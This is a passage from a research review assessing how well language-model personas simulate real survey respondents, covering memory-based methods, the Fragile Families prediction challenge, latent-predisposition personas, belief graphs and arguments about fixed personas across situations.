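LifeMem does better than the version with random events, which Hexi Wang and colleagues take as a sign that people's own histories matter. But only LifeMem has an adapter, so most of its lead could come from the training. The adapter learns from real survey answers, which might teach the model how people in general answer this survey. Giving each person a stranger's adapter would test this, but the team didn't do so.

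The profile is also a weak baseline because it dates from the start of the record, while LifeMem receives the events of the current wave before answering that wave's questions. By the fifteenth wave, the profile is about fourteen years old. Part of LifeMem's advantage may come from recent information, which an updated profile could supply without any history.

The other three measures improved less:

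| Gap between real and simulated people (profile → LifeMem) | Llama | Ministral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety within groups | 0.38 → 0.29 | 0.36 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.25 |
| Variety overall | 0.50 → 0.37 | 0.46 → 0.27 | 0.43 → 0.29 |
| Answers in successive waves | 0.39 → 0.33 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.35 → 0.31 |

Variety within groups is the chance that two people with the same label, such as the same sex or marital status, give different answers. If two real people disagree half the time, a gap of 0.29 would mean two simulated people disagree only about 21% of the time. Overall variety is the entropy of the answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Using strangers' events produced 35% to 46% of the improvement in variety within groups and 29% to 44% of the improvement in overall variety.

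The last row concerns change. For 50 questions asked in every wave, the researchers counted how often people switched from each answer to each of the others, or kept the same answer, between consecutive waves. They compared the real and simulated counts using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure related to KL divergence that stays finite when a count is zero. The error fell by 14% with Llama, 12% with Qwen and 6% with Ministral, though the fall with Ministral wasn't statistically significant. Using strangers' events reduced this error little or not at all, which counts in LifeMem's favour.

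But a simulation also scores better on this measure if it gets the overall mix of answers right. Suppose 60% of people say yes in both waves, 30% say no in both, and 5% switch in each direction. A simulation in which everybody always says yes has an error of 0.16. One in which 65% always say yes and 35% always say no has an error of 0.04, although nobody in it changes their mind either. Part of the small improvement may therefore come from a better overall mix of answers rather than more realistic change.

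None of the four measures tests whether each person's simulated answers match that person's real ones. Swapping two people's entire sets of simulated answers would leave three of the measures unchanged, and the fourth too if the two people belonged to the same groups. LifeMem may well predict individuals better than a profile does, since it has much more information about them, but these results can't show whether it does.

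### Looking up memories or training on them

A model can look up events in a written record or absorb the record by training an adapter, a small add-on to the model. In the LifeMem test, the adapter alone brought the mix of answers closer to the real mix than retrieved events alone did, in all three models. Retrieved events did slightly better on variety within groups with Llama and Qwen. Combining the two methods worked best. Retrieving more events helped at first, but the gains became uneven beyond about 20. Putting as much of the history into the prompt as would fit, newest first, did about as well as using five well-chosen events.

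*Individual Turing Test* (Guo, 2026) used more than ten years of one volunteer's private messages to compare training a model on the messages with using retrieval and memory systems. People who knew the volunteer chose which of several replies was most likely to be the volunteer's own. No method passed, though all did much better when strangers judged. Training worked best for the style of everyday chat, while retrieval and memory systems worked better on questions about opinions and preferences.

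One volunteer is very little evidence, but the pattern fits the doubts about LifeMem's adapter. Training may be good at teaching a model how somebody talks, or how survey respondents tend to answer. Finding what a particular person said about a topic seems to help more than training when the goal is to work out what they think about it.

### Do memories help if the life is invented?

A builder who samples traits has no panel data, but can have a model invent a past for each simulated person. The LifeMem experiment tested this by expanding each profile into a background story. The stories achieved 23% of LifeMem's improvement in KL divergence with Llama, 41% with Ministral and 32% with Qwen. Using five random events from real strangers achieved a larger improvement with all three models. The stories probably help in the same way as the strangers' events, by making the prompts less alike.

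Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CloneMem*, invented life histories for ten characters to test memory systems. They started with Big Five settings for each character, planned the broad course of the character's life over one to three years, divided it into phases, and generated diaries, social media posts and messages. Most of the histories are longer than 500,000 tokens. The models answered 1,183 questions that a close friend might ask, such as how and why the character's feelings about something had changed.

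Plain search over the original texts mostly found the relevant records better than A-Mem and Mem0, two systems that reorganise or summarise memories. Hu and colleagues suspect that summarising removes details needed to find a record later. With GPT-4o-mini, plain search over ten records found only 28% of the relevant texts, yet the model answered 88.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 89.3% when it was given exactly the right texts. Many of the multiple-choice questions can evidently be answered from a fraction of the evidence.

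CloneMem tests the ability to find and use records, and the same process generated both the lives and the answer key. If a model invents a character's divorce because the character is high in neuroticism, remembering the divorce can make the character consistent, but it doesn't make the character more like any real divorced person.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations instead. Ten people agreed to release the 27,218 messages they had exchanged with an AI companion over periods of up to 120 days. In a random sample, only 3.4% of people's messages depended on anything outside the current thread. When one did, the message it depended on was typically 2,157 messages earlier. Searching only the latest messages was enough in 95.9% of all cases, but in only 2.2% of those where the needed message was far back.

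The systems were bad at telling when the past mattered. When the researchers labelled earlier messages as "memories", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when the reply didn't need it. Three systems read the full histories and described each person. They recovered much of what the people had revealed, but also added traits that the conversations didn't support.

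The 3.4% figure is based on about 40 cases, and two of the ten people wrote or received 73% of the messages. The figure also includes only messages that need an earlier one to make sense. Petra's childhood could influence everything she writes about money without her ever mentioning it. Still, repeatedly mentioning formative experiences probably makes a simulated person less realistic, and memory systems tuned on invented lives, where every question is about the past, will tend to produce people who do this.

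Invented memories can also reintroduce the model's own habits. Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *MICROVERSE*, put 25 characters played by Claude Haiku 4.5 in a world short of water and let them revise their own descriptions after reflecting on events. Of the 111 moral rules the characters added, 27 were about not deceiving themselves. A ruthless character who grows more honest may be responding to its experiences, to a prompt that invites change, or to the training that makes Claude a helpful assistant. Ng and colleagues say their experiments can't separate these explanations.

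### Other tests on panel data

*Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built digital twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel using only their answers from 2023, although the panel has run since 1984. The twins then answered 183 held-back questions. In the best case, using Qwen 3, the typical correlation with people's real answers rose from 0.30 with demographics to 0.59 with all 728 other answers, which raised the share of variance explained from about 9% to 35%. The held-back questions were chosen at random from the same survey, so the twins often had answers to closely related ones. Even so, a test of long histories should measure what they add to a detailed account of the present, and the LifeMem experiment doesn't make that comparison.

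Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested whether models could predict a person's survey answers from that person's earlier ones. They used Americans' Changing Lives, a panel with six waves from 1986 to 2019. Given answers from earlier waves, the models predicted an answer from the last wave, which came eight years after the one before. Of 35 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, the best, Yi 1.5 34B, predicted correctly 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimate that raising accuracy by five percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much training computation, and that accuracy would level off at about 77%. Their forecast covers only the first stage of training, so it doesn't rule out faster progress by other means. It suggests that this task will improve more slowly with scale than simulating opinions in well-documented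 countries.

Predicting who will change their answer is harder than predicting what people will say, because most people give the same answer as last time. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (Lin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking 1,034 Americans about their finances and the economy three times between September and November 2026. Its system, ConsumerSim, started from each person's first answers and updated them using only public news and economic data. From one survey to the next, 68% to 85% of people gave exactly the same answer, depending on the question.

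ConsumerSim predicted changes in the gaps between groups much better than changes in individuals. Across 14 comparisons, such as Democrats against Republicans or stockholders against others, the predicted and real changes in the gap correlated at 0.93, or 0.77 without the three comparisons by party. For individuals, the correlation between predicted and real change was 0.089 once the researchers allowed for where each person started. The individual predictions were better than chance but explained less than 1% of the variation in how people changed.

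Change itself may be hard to predict from such facts. A statistical model trained on the real changes, using the same demographic and economic facts, scored only 0.034. Adding psychological traits and financial vulnerability raised the score to 0.168. A memory can also produce too much change, since simulated people in some set-ups already change their answers more often than real people do. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), real people switched sides on 8.1% of questions within ten days, while ordinary personas played by a Qwen model did so on 15% to 18%.

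### The Fragile Families Challenge

Sociologists had already found that lives are hard to predict, even from long records. The Fragile Families study followed more than 4,000 children born in large American cities around 2000, through interviews and assessments of the children, parents and teachers. In 2017 its organisers gave researchers the data from birth to age nine and challenged them to predict six outcomes at age 15. According to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), 160 teams took part.

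The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the best scores as 0.23 for whether the household had suffered material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent had been laid off. The best entries predicted only modestly better than a regression with four variables chosen by an expert.

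Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) tested 484 outcomes in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, because six outcomes might have been an unlucky choice. They prepared over 15,000 facts about the families and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of outcomes the chosen model did no better than guessing the average. A regression on a single fact did almost as well, with a median difference of 0.01.

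The most predictable outcomes were mostly ones that change slowly or regularly. R² was 0.63 for whether the main caregiver was married to the child's other parent, 0.62 for the child's height and 0.53 for household income. Outcomes about parents were more predictable (median R² of 0.11) than outcomes about the teenagers (0.02), which is mildly encouraging for simulations of adults.

The Challenge was a harder task than LifeMem's because its data stopped six years before the outcomes, while LifeMem can use this year's events to answer this year's questions. The Challenge is a better guide to what happens when a builder gives simulated people a realistic past and then simulates their later years without new data. Its entrants mostly used conventional methods, and a language model that reads life events in order might find something they missed.

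*Predictability of Complex Systems* suggests three reasons for the poor results. Much happens between ages 9 and 15 that the data can't contain. Some outcomes, such as a parent's layoff, are rare and noisy. And the teams made very similar errors on the same people, which suggests the problem was the data rather than the methods.

*The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) describes how sociologists went back to interview some of the families, using the Challenge's predictions of school grades to choose which ones. In the version published in 2024, they concluded that people should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

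*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports on a recent competition to predict births in the Netherlands. One entry was a language model trained on life histories of about three pages each, which a program had written from government records. Births remained hard to predict. Cantrell and colleagues cite research in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than records covering a far larger population, largely because the survey had asked people whether they intended to have children.

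## What do richer models of values and beliefs add?

If people's stated intentions can predict births better than official records, including someone's beliefs in a persona may improve it more than including their biography. Some researchers draw values and opinions at random so that simulated people disagree realistically. Others want to map how one real person's beliefs support each other, so that a model can infer what would change that person's mind.

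### How loosely people's opinions hang together

Many people who want stricter climate policy also want lower taxes. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* tests whether simulated people have such mixed views. The researchers gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans. They then had the models answer questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey on federal spending, and a survey on climate, banks, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes.

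Correlations between simulated opinions on unrelated subjects were 1.6 to 4.6 times as high as those among real people. If two opinions correlate at 0.15 among real people, one explains about 2% of the variation in the other. A correlation 1.6 times as high explains 6%, and one 4.6 times as high explains nearly half. Party identification explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and simulated members of the same party disagreed with each other less than real members do.

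In his 1964 essay *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, the political scientist Philip Converse compared the opinions of candidates for Congress with those of a sample of the public. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the average link between two opinions on domestic issues was 0.53 among the candidates and 0.23 among the public. Only about 2.5% of the public judged parties and candidates mainly by an abstract idea such as liberalism. Converse thought that people who follow politics closely learn which opinions are supposed to go together, while most others form their opinions one issue at a time. The simulated public's opinions fit together more like those of the candidates than those of the real public.

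The comparison uses recent human answers, so it doesn't depend on Converse's figures, which predate large changes in American parties. When the researchers compared two samples of real people in the same way, the correlations between subjects differed by at most 8%.

GPT-6.1-Sol, the frontier model in the test, was the most extreme on every measure. The spread of its answers within each party was only 41% of the human spread. But the researchers tested it on only one survey, and it answered all 14 questions at once, which gave it more opportunity to make each answer fit the earlier ones. The two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, answered the questions separately. The result therefore shows that a model from autumn 2026 still produces too little variety within each party, but not that stronger models are worse in this respect.

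### Noise or stable differences

An easy way to loosen these correlations is to make the answers more random. If each answer contains independent noise, then

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of question A × reliability of question B),

where reliability is the stable share of the variation in people's answers. With an underlying correlation of 0.40, two questions with a reliability of 0.9 correlate at 0.36. If reliability falls to 0.45, they correlate at 0.18. The second population looks more open-minded, but its members are partly rolling dice.

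Most of the usual remedies made simulated people less reliable when researchers tried them on Qwen. Plain demographic personas were only 52% as reliable as real people who had answered one of the surveys twice, ten days apart. Raising the temperature lowered this figure to 34%, telling the model that real people hold mixed views lowered it to 44%, and adding invented backstories to the profile lowered it to between 33% and 43%. Anthology's matched life stories did best, at 59%.

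To measure how wrong the correlations were, the researchers compared the simulated and human correlation for every pair of questions:

correlation error = √Σ(simulated correlation − human correlation)².

The instruction and the added backstories brought Qwen's error to about 1.5. The error rose to between 2.2 and 2.5 when the researchers forced the same personas to answer consistently.

Noise doesn't explain all of the improvement, though, and asking for mixed views can evidently produce some stable differences, at least in some models. At 90% of human reliability, the best wording of the instruction had an error of 2.15, against 2.51 for plain personas. With Gemma, the basic instruction reduced the error from 2.64 to 2.20 while reliability stayed at 90% of the human level.

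Converse thought that many people's answers were close to random because they had no real opinion to report. Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that much of the instability came from imprecise survey questions. The ten-day survey fits Achen's view better. Independents' answers had a reliability of 0.75, compared with 0.65 for strong partisans, whereas people without real opinions would be expected to answer less consistently. Strength of partisanship is only a rough substitute for interest in politics, but the result supports simulating uninterested people with unusual combinations of stable opinions rather than random answers.

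### One persona, step by step

The researchers attempt this with Latent-Predisposition Personas (LPP). One example starts with the demographics of a real respondent, a white, college-educated man in his thirties who is a liberal and a strong Democrat. The program then draws the persona's predispositions at random.

It starts with political engagement, which is high for 25% of personas, medium for 35% and low for 40%. This man's engagement is low, so his description includes the sentence "You rarely follow politics." It then adds six broad values, each equally likely to be "not very", "somewhat" or "very" important to him. Fairness and thinking for himself are very important to him, and personal success is not very important.

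Finally, the program decides where he departs from his party. For each topic d it draws a number from a bell curve,

z_d ~ N(0, 1),

and turns it into words using cut-offs at 0.4k and 1.2k, where k is 0.6 for people with low engagement and 1.6 for those with medium engagement. Suppose his number for taxes is 0.9, in the conservative direction. His cut-offs are 0.24 and 0.72, so the persona describes him as "noticeably more conservative" on taxes than most people who share his politics. With medium engagement the cut-offs would be 0.64 and 1.92, and the same number would make him "somewhat" more conservative. Highly engaged personas get no departures at all, in line with Converse's finding. The other draws make this man somewhat more conservative than his party on climate and veterans' care, and noticeably more liberal on banks and infrastructure.

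The model reads this description and gives a probability for each possible answer. Suppose a tax question has four options, with probabilities of 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. Two answers drawn from these would agree only 30% of the time, so the program sharpens the probabilities p:

sharpened p ∝ p^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15.

The favourite option rises from 40% to 86%, the runner-up falls to 13%, and two draws now agree 76% of the time.

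The last step is calibration, which uses tables of how real Democrats, independents and Republicans answered as groups. If 70% of simulated Democrats support a tax cut but only 60% of real ones do, the program turns one in seven of their "support" answers into "oppose". Personas that were more supportive than others stay that way. But a persona that always supported the cut now does so only 86% of the time, so calibration puts back some of the noise that sharpening removed.

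### What the predispositions improved

On the survey used to design the method, LPP with Qwen reached 95% of human reliability. Its correlation error was 1.68, compared with 1.10 between two samples of real people. Averaged over the 91 pairs of questions, a simulated correlation was typically off by about 0.18, while the human samples typically differed by about 0.12.

Personas with an invented life story had a lower error, 1.46, but only 43% of human reliability. They would do just as well for a single table of which opinions go together, but much worse for a study that questions the same people before and after a message, because many answers would change for no reason.

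The researchers therefore also compared the methods at the same reliability, 90% of the human level. The last column is a calculation from their figures.

| Survey and model | Error of the best alternative | Error of LPP | Difference between human samples | Gap closed by LPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five policy topics, Qwen | 2.15 | 1.65 | 1.10 | 48% |
| Five policy topics, Gemma | 2.16 | 1.70 | 1.10 | 43% |
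| General Social Survey, Qwen | 1.36 | 1.11 | 0.72 | 39% |
| General Social Survey, Gemma | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Federal spending, Qwen | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 32% |
| Federal spending, Gemma | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 18% |

LPP did best in all six cases, although its advantage in the last row is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers designed the method on one survey and changed only the topic names for the other two, so its results are less likely to come merely from tuning it to one set of questions.

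Values contributed little. Removing them raised Qwen's error from 1.68 to 1.78 but lowered Gemma's from 1.84 to 1.74. Departures from the party line mattered more, since removing them raised Qwen's error to 1.85 and Gemma's to 2.36. Replacing all the predispositions with hobbies and daily routines gave Qwen an error of 2.10, so the benefit didn't come from a longer prompt.

In another test, the researchers left the predispositions out of the prompt and shifted each plain persona's answers on each topic by a random amount that stayed fixed for that persona and topic. At 90% of human reliability, this reduced Qwen's error from 2.51 to 1.74, about nine-tenths of the improvement that LPP achieved. It worked equally well when the size of the shifts didn't depend on engagement. Nearly all of Qwen's improvement therefore didn't require describing values or political interest in the prompt. The shifts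 barely reduced Gemma's error, so the written description did matter for that model.

A persona also has to include a departure for every topic it will be asked about, because a few unusual opinions don't lead the model to generate others. When the researchers specified departures for only three of the five topics, correlations involving the other two stayed at 1.53 times the human level, almost the same as with plain personas.

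The method only partly worked for GPT-6.1-Sol. With calibration to overall totals, the method's error was 2.47, compared with 3.91 for the next best method. But with calibration to separate totals for each party, its error was 2.22, and the simple instruction to hold mixed views did better, at 1.91. GPT-6.1-Sol applied each departure to every question on its topic, so a persona that was "more conservative on climate" became more conservative on every climate question. The model's answers were already at least as consistent as people's, so it didn't have the open models' problem with noise.

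Even with LPP, simulated people overreacted to news stories. In the federal spending study, reading a story that emphasised a subject such as crime or terrorism changed real people's support for related spending by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Plain personas changed by 0.64 with Qwen and 0.45 with Gemma. LPP reduced this to 0.39 and 0.31, still three to four times the effect on real people. All three surveys are also American, and a method based on departures from one of two party lines may not work in a country with many parties.

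### A better population made of nobody in particular

The Democrat who is conservative about taxes shares his demographics with a real respondent, but the program drew his opinions without using that respondent's answers, so the persona contains no other information about the real man. The researchers drew every persona's predispositions six times, and each draw could give this Democrat different views on climate and taxes. Qwen's error stayed between 1.60 and 1.76, so all six sets of personas matched the population about equally well.

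Joan and Petra would get different personas, but the differences would match the real women only by chance, as they would with invented biographies. Random departures also make predictions about individuals less accurate on average. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* does not claim to match individual respondents.

### Beliefs as a graph that can change

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose GenMinds, short for Generative Minds, as a way to store a person's beliefs. An AI interviewer asks the person why they support a policy and what they think affects what. A language model turns the answers into a graph in which each point is a concept, such as fairness or safety, and each arrow means that the person thinks one concept affects another. Each arrow also records whether the effect is positive or negative, and how confident the system is that the person holds that belief.

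In interviews about surveillance cameras, for example, one answer was that greater transparency helps investigations, which reduces crime and makes the public safer. Another was that people worry less about privacy when they know how their data is used. The graph therefore has one path from transparency through crime to public safety, and another from transparency through privacy concern to opposition to cameras.

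A program can then ask what would happen if the cameras became more transparent:

do(transparency = high).

The "do" tells the program to set transparency to "high", ignore whatever would normally influence it, and calculate the effects along the arrows. In the example, the probability of being concerned about privacy falls from 0.7 to 0.3, and that of opposing cameras from 0.7 to 0.2.

A graph could help explain why the person's opposition to cameras changed. Even if they opposed cameras whenever they were worried about privacy and never otherwise, a fall of 0.4 in worry could reduce opposition by only 0.4. Opposition falls by 0.5, so some of the change must come by another path, perhaps the belief about crime. A researcher could look for that path in the graph and ask the person whether it is right, which isn't possible with a persona that only gives a new answer.

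But somebody has to supply the probabilities, and people rarely state them when they explain their opinions. In the example, the confidence assigned to a link depends on how often or how strongly the person mentions it. Someone may mention crime constantly and still not change their mind about cameras when crime falls.

Li and colleagues also expect small pieces of a graph to be reusable. Someone who has explained their views on housing density and on public transport might not need another interview about a plan to build flats near stations, because the program could combine the two sets of beliefs. They outline a test called RECAP (REconstructing CAusal Paths), which would compare a simulated person's graph with a real one and check whether opinions change sensibly when an assumption changes. It would also check whether the simulation represents the different ways that different kinds of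 people reason. They present both GenMinds and RECAP as designs, without experimental results.

### Are people too inconsistent for this?

Real people contradict themselves, so a tidy graph of beliefs might describe someone more rational than any actual person. Li and colleagues respond that they don't require beliefs to be consistent. A person can hold two conflicting beliefs for reasons that a graph can show, such as wanting cheaper housing but fearing what new flats would do to the street. They want simulations to reproduce contradictions like this one, not ones that arise because the model answered two prompts separately. This is reasonable, but it makes simulations harder to test, because a researcher can tell a realistic contradiction from a mistake only by knowing what the real person said on both subjects.

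They also consider the objection that people, like models, invent reasons after the event. They reply that human explanations, however flawed, still draw on memory, values and beliefs about causes, while a model's explanations do not. The choice-blindness experiments count against this reply, because people in them readily explained choices they had never made. The objection also applies to GenMinds itself, because its graphs are built entirely from what people say about their reasons. A graph could accurately record Petra's explanation for keeping her job and still be wrong about what would make her leave.

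They accept that any large simulation has to generalise about groups, but want its generalisations to reflect how beliefs vary with combinations of age, race, class and experience. Nobody could interview enough people to cover every combination, so a large simulation would still have to guess many of the graphs.

### Can models predict how a person's beliefs change?

Much of the same team later built HugAgent, the set of interviews about healthcare, surveillance and zoning. Models had to infer what people already believed and predict how they would respond to a change, such as a rule that camera footage may be kept for only two days. For each change, participants had given a new opinion from 1 to 10 and rated from 1 to 5 how much various reasons now mattered to them. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points of the participant's answer on the 1-to-10 scale, or within one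 point on the 1-to-5 scale.

| Source of the prediction | Existing beliefs, correct | Responses to a change, correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same person two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Best model on each task | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's interview | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o with their interview on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with demographics only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with someone else's interview | 54.5% | 39.3% |
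| The most common answer, for everyone | 65.8% | 58.2% |

Models came fairly close to people's own consistency on existing beliefs, but not on responses to a change, where several were barely more accurate than always choosing the most common answer. That baseline needs checking, because its reported average error is too large to be consistent with its accuracy. The figures for people's own consistency come from only 13 participants, but the gap on responses to a change is too wide for the small sample to explain.

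In HugAgent, someone else's interview was no better than demographics alone. Strangers' memories did help in the LifeMem experiment, but LifeMem measured groups, while HugAgent scores each person's own answers.

An interview on another topic improved GPT-4o's predictions of participants' responses by only about five points, which casts doubt on reusing beliefs across topics. Some people do apply the same concern to different topics. For example, one participant opposed taller apartment buildings because he feared crime, and supported cameras because he thought they prevented it. The models may have failed to pick up such connections, or most participants may not have had them.

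Li and colleagues found that the models' main weakness was predicting whether an opinion would change at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o got this right 49% of the time, compared with 80% for people's own repeated answers. When it correctly predicted a change, it also got the direction right 89% of the time. Longer interviews didn't help, because the useful evidence was usually in a few answers, often early ones. HugAgent's chatbot uses a belief graph to choose its questions, but the tested models predicted from the conversation itself. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a graph would have improved the predictions.

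In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) used graphs to update beliefs. They first had GPT-5 argue with real people about claims such as "social media are making people stupid", and after each message asked the people how much they agreed. About half hardly changed their views, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then returned partway to their original positions.

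Their simulated person has a small graph for each claim, with three or four supporting beliefs on average, such as whether short videos reduce attention. A language model splits each message into separate arguments. A program then raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs those arguments concern, and the language model writes a reply based on the new probabilities. GPT-5.4 rated how human the conversations and changes of belief looked, from 0 to 100:

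| Who was being persuaded | Rating |
|---|---|
| Real people | 80.0 |
| Language model with a program updating the graph | 81.3 |
| Language model alone | 64.7 |
| Language model with the graph in its prompt | 64.2 |

Having a program calculate the changes made a large difference, while describing the graph to the model had no effect. This gives some support to GenMinds, which also leaves the updating to a program. But a rating of how human something looks doesn't measure whether a simulated person changes their mind when a particular real person would. The graphs are also specific to claims, not to individuals. Simulated people differ in how strongly they initially believe the claim and in whether logic, emotion or authority sways them, but Moore and colleagues assigned these differences instead of measuring them, much as LPP draws its predispositions.

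In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real people one by one. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs, showed them three Reddit comments on each topic, and asked again. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, then simulated each participant.

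When the models had a participant's real starting opinion, five of the six showed no overall bias in either direction. Their predictions of final opinions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale, and the sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, was off by 0.90. Some of this accuracy comes from the starting opinion itself, because people often didn't change their minds. The models changed opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. When they had to infer the starting opinion from the persona, they got both it and the later change wrong. Demographics and personality traits had no consistent effect on accuracy.

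Models changed opinions too often here and too rarely in HugAgent, but the tasks differed. HugAgent's participants imagined a new policy, while these participants read strangers' comments. In both cases, the models had trouble predicting when a person would hold firm.

Pohl and colleagues point out another problem for simulated debates with several rounds. Each round starts with the opinions from the end of the last one, so even a simulation that begins with real people's opinions can gradually drift away from them.

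## Can a fixed persona change with the situation as a real person does?

People can keep the same beliefs for years and still act quite differently from one hour to the next. Joan might say almost nothing in a staff meeting and then do most of the talking at dinner with friends. Most personas are fixed, so the model gets the same description of Joan both times and has to infer how she would act in each setting.

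### How much people vary from hour to hour

In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), the psychologist William Fleeson describes studies in which people used a handheld computer several times a day for a few weeks to rate how well each of five broad traits described what they were doing, on a scale from 1 to 7. A typical person's ratings varied more between occasions than average ratings varied between people. In the original three studies, reported in Fleeson's *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), the typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait within two or three weeks. *How Stable, Really?* describes later research that also found more variation within people than between them.

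People's averages, however, hardly changed. A person's average rating in one week correlated at about 0.9 with their average in another. But correlations between the same people's behavior in two different situations were no higher than 0.3 to 0.4, so the most talkative person at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar.

A standard formula shows how both results can be true. Let ρ be the share of the variation in single ratings that comes from stable differences between people. If the ratings are otherwise unrelated, the averages of two sets of n ratings correlate at

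nρ ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

With ρ = 0.2, two single ratings from the same person correlate at only 0.2, but averages of 36 ratings, about five a day for a week, correlate at 0.90. An accurate extraversion score could therefore predict fairly well how talkative Joan is over a month, but only poorly how talkative she is in Tuesday's meeting. *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life* gives 0.21 as the typical correlation between someone's extraversion score and a single report of how extraverted they are being.

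Some of the variation within a person must be error, since people rate themselves hastily and in different moods, but not all of it is. Fleeson found that some people consistently vary more than others, and that for extraversion this difference partly reflects how strongly they react to what is going on around them.

### If-then patterns and traits as distributions

In a 1994 study, Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright recorded how children with emotional difficulties behaved at a summer camp. A Macmillan textbook figure, *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, shows two children who were about equally aggressive overall, but in very different situations. A similar Macmillan figure, *Personality in context*, covers five kinds of contact with adults and other children. An average score makes two such children look the same, though a camp counsellor would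 soon learn to handle them differently.

Mischel and Shoda called these patterns "if-then" profiles. For example, a child might shout if an adult tells her off but walk away if another child teases her. They thought the pattern was part of someone's personality, not noise around a trait. In their theory, people differ in how they interpret a situation, what they expect to happen, what they want, and how these thoughts and feelings trigger one another. One child may hear a warning as an insult and another as a sign that somebody is paying attention.

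*Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) combines this view with the Big Five. It treats a trait as a distribution of momentary states and separately explains what produces each state. Joan's extraversion score of 2.8 is then the middle of a range. A complete description would also include the width of that range and what moves her up and down within it.

A builder could easily add this spread by drawing a new extraversion level for Joan each time she appears, from a bell curve centred on 2.8. Her behaviour would then vary as much as a real person's, but whether she was talkative at a given meeting or dinner would be random. To reproduce the if-then pattern, the builder would need to know which situations make Joan quiet.

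### Harry and Feng's argument

Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, argue that fixed personas cannot reproduce such patterns. They write a person's behaviour Y as

Y = f(τ, I, X) + ε.

Here τ stands for stable attributes such as age, values and habits, I is the active identity (the one the situation calls up), X is the situation itself, and ε is noise. In a simulation, the function f is the language model. The idea of an active identity comes partly from the economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton, who argued that people follow the norms of the social category they identify with at the time. Joan might follow the norms of an employee in the meeting and those of a friend at dinner.

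In one of Harry and Feng's examples, a city tests the wording of a flood warning on simulated residents. A real resident may ignore a text message from the city but leave at once when a neighbour knocks. A simulated resident may reject every version of the warning if its persona includes "distrusts authorities" and accept every version if it doesn't.

A fixed persona can still respond to a situation. Almost everybody is quieter in a meeting than at dinner, and a model knows that. Harry and Feng's argument concerns the way one person's response differs from everyone else's. Suppose Joan and Petra are equally talkative overall, on an invented scale from 1 to 7:

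| | Staff meeting | Dinner with friends | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Petra | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 5 | 4 |

To find what is left after allowing for the person and the situation, they calculate

R = rating − person's average − situation's average + overall average.

For Joan in the meeting, R = 2 − 4 − 3 + 4 = −1, and for Petra it is +1. These departures are the counterpart of question-specific deviations in surveys, with situations in place of questions. Harry and Feng then split R into a part that is typical of people like Joan and a remainder, Δ, that is hers alone:

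R = typical response of the person's type + Δ.

If people of Joan's type usually come out at −0.6 in meetings, then Δ = −0.4.

They propose three checks for any simulation that is supposed to show how people act in different situations. How much of the variation lies between people? How large are the departures R? And do the simulated departures correlate with Δ, the part that belongs to one person? Their main proposition is that fixed personas must fail the last check, because

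Cov(simulated R, Δ) = 0,

which means that the simulated departures are unrelated to the real person's own.

The proposition needs two main assumptions. The first is that the persona contains no information about Δ beyond the person's type and demographics. The second is that the situations in which the person appears contain none either. The second assumption holds when an experimenter assigns situations at random, but may not hold when people choose their own.

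A fixed-persona system's output depends only on the persona, the situation and random noise. The proof assumes that, once we know the person's type and demographics, the persona and the situation reveal nothing more about Δ, either separately or together, and that the noise is unrelated to the person. The output is therefore unrelated to Δ among people of the same type. Differences between types can't create a correlation either, because Δ by definition averages zero within every type. The proof doesn't depend on the size of the model or the length of the persona.

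### Could the persona contain the rules?

A builder could write Joan's if-then pattern into her persona: "In meetings Joan says little because her manager is there. With friends she does most of the talking." This text stays the same in every situation, but it gives the model what it needs to make her quiet in meetings and talkative with friends. A fixed persona can therefore contain information about particular situations, although Harry and Feng reason that it can't.

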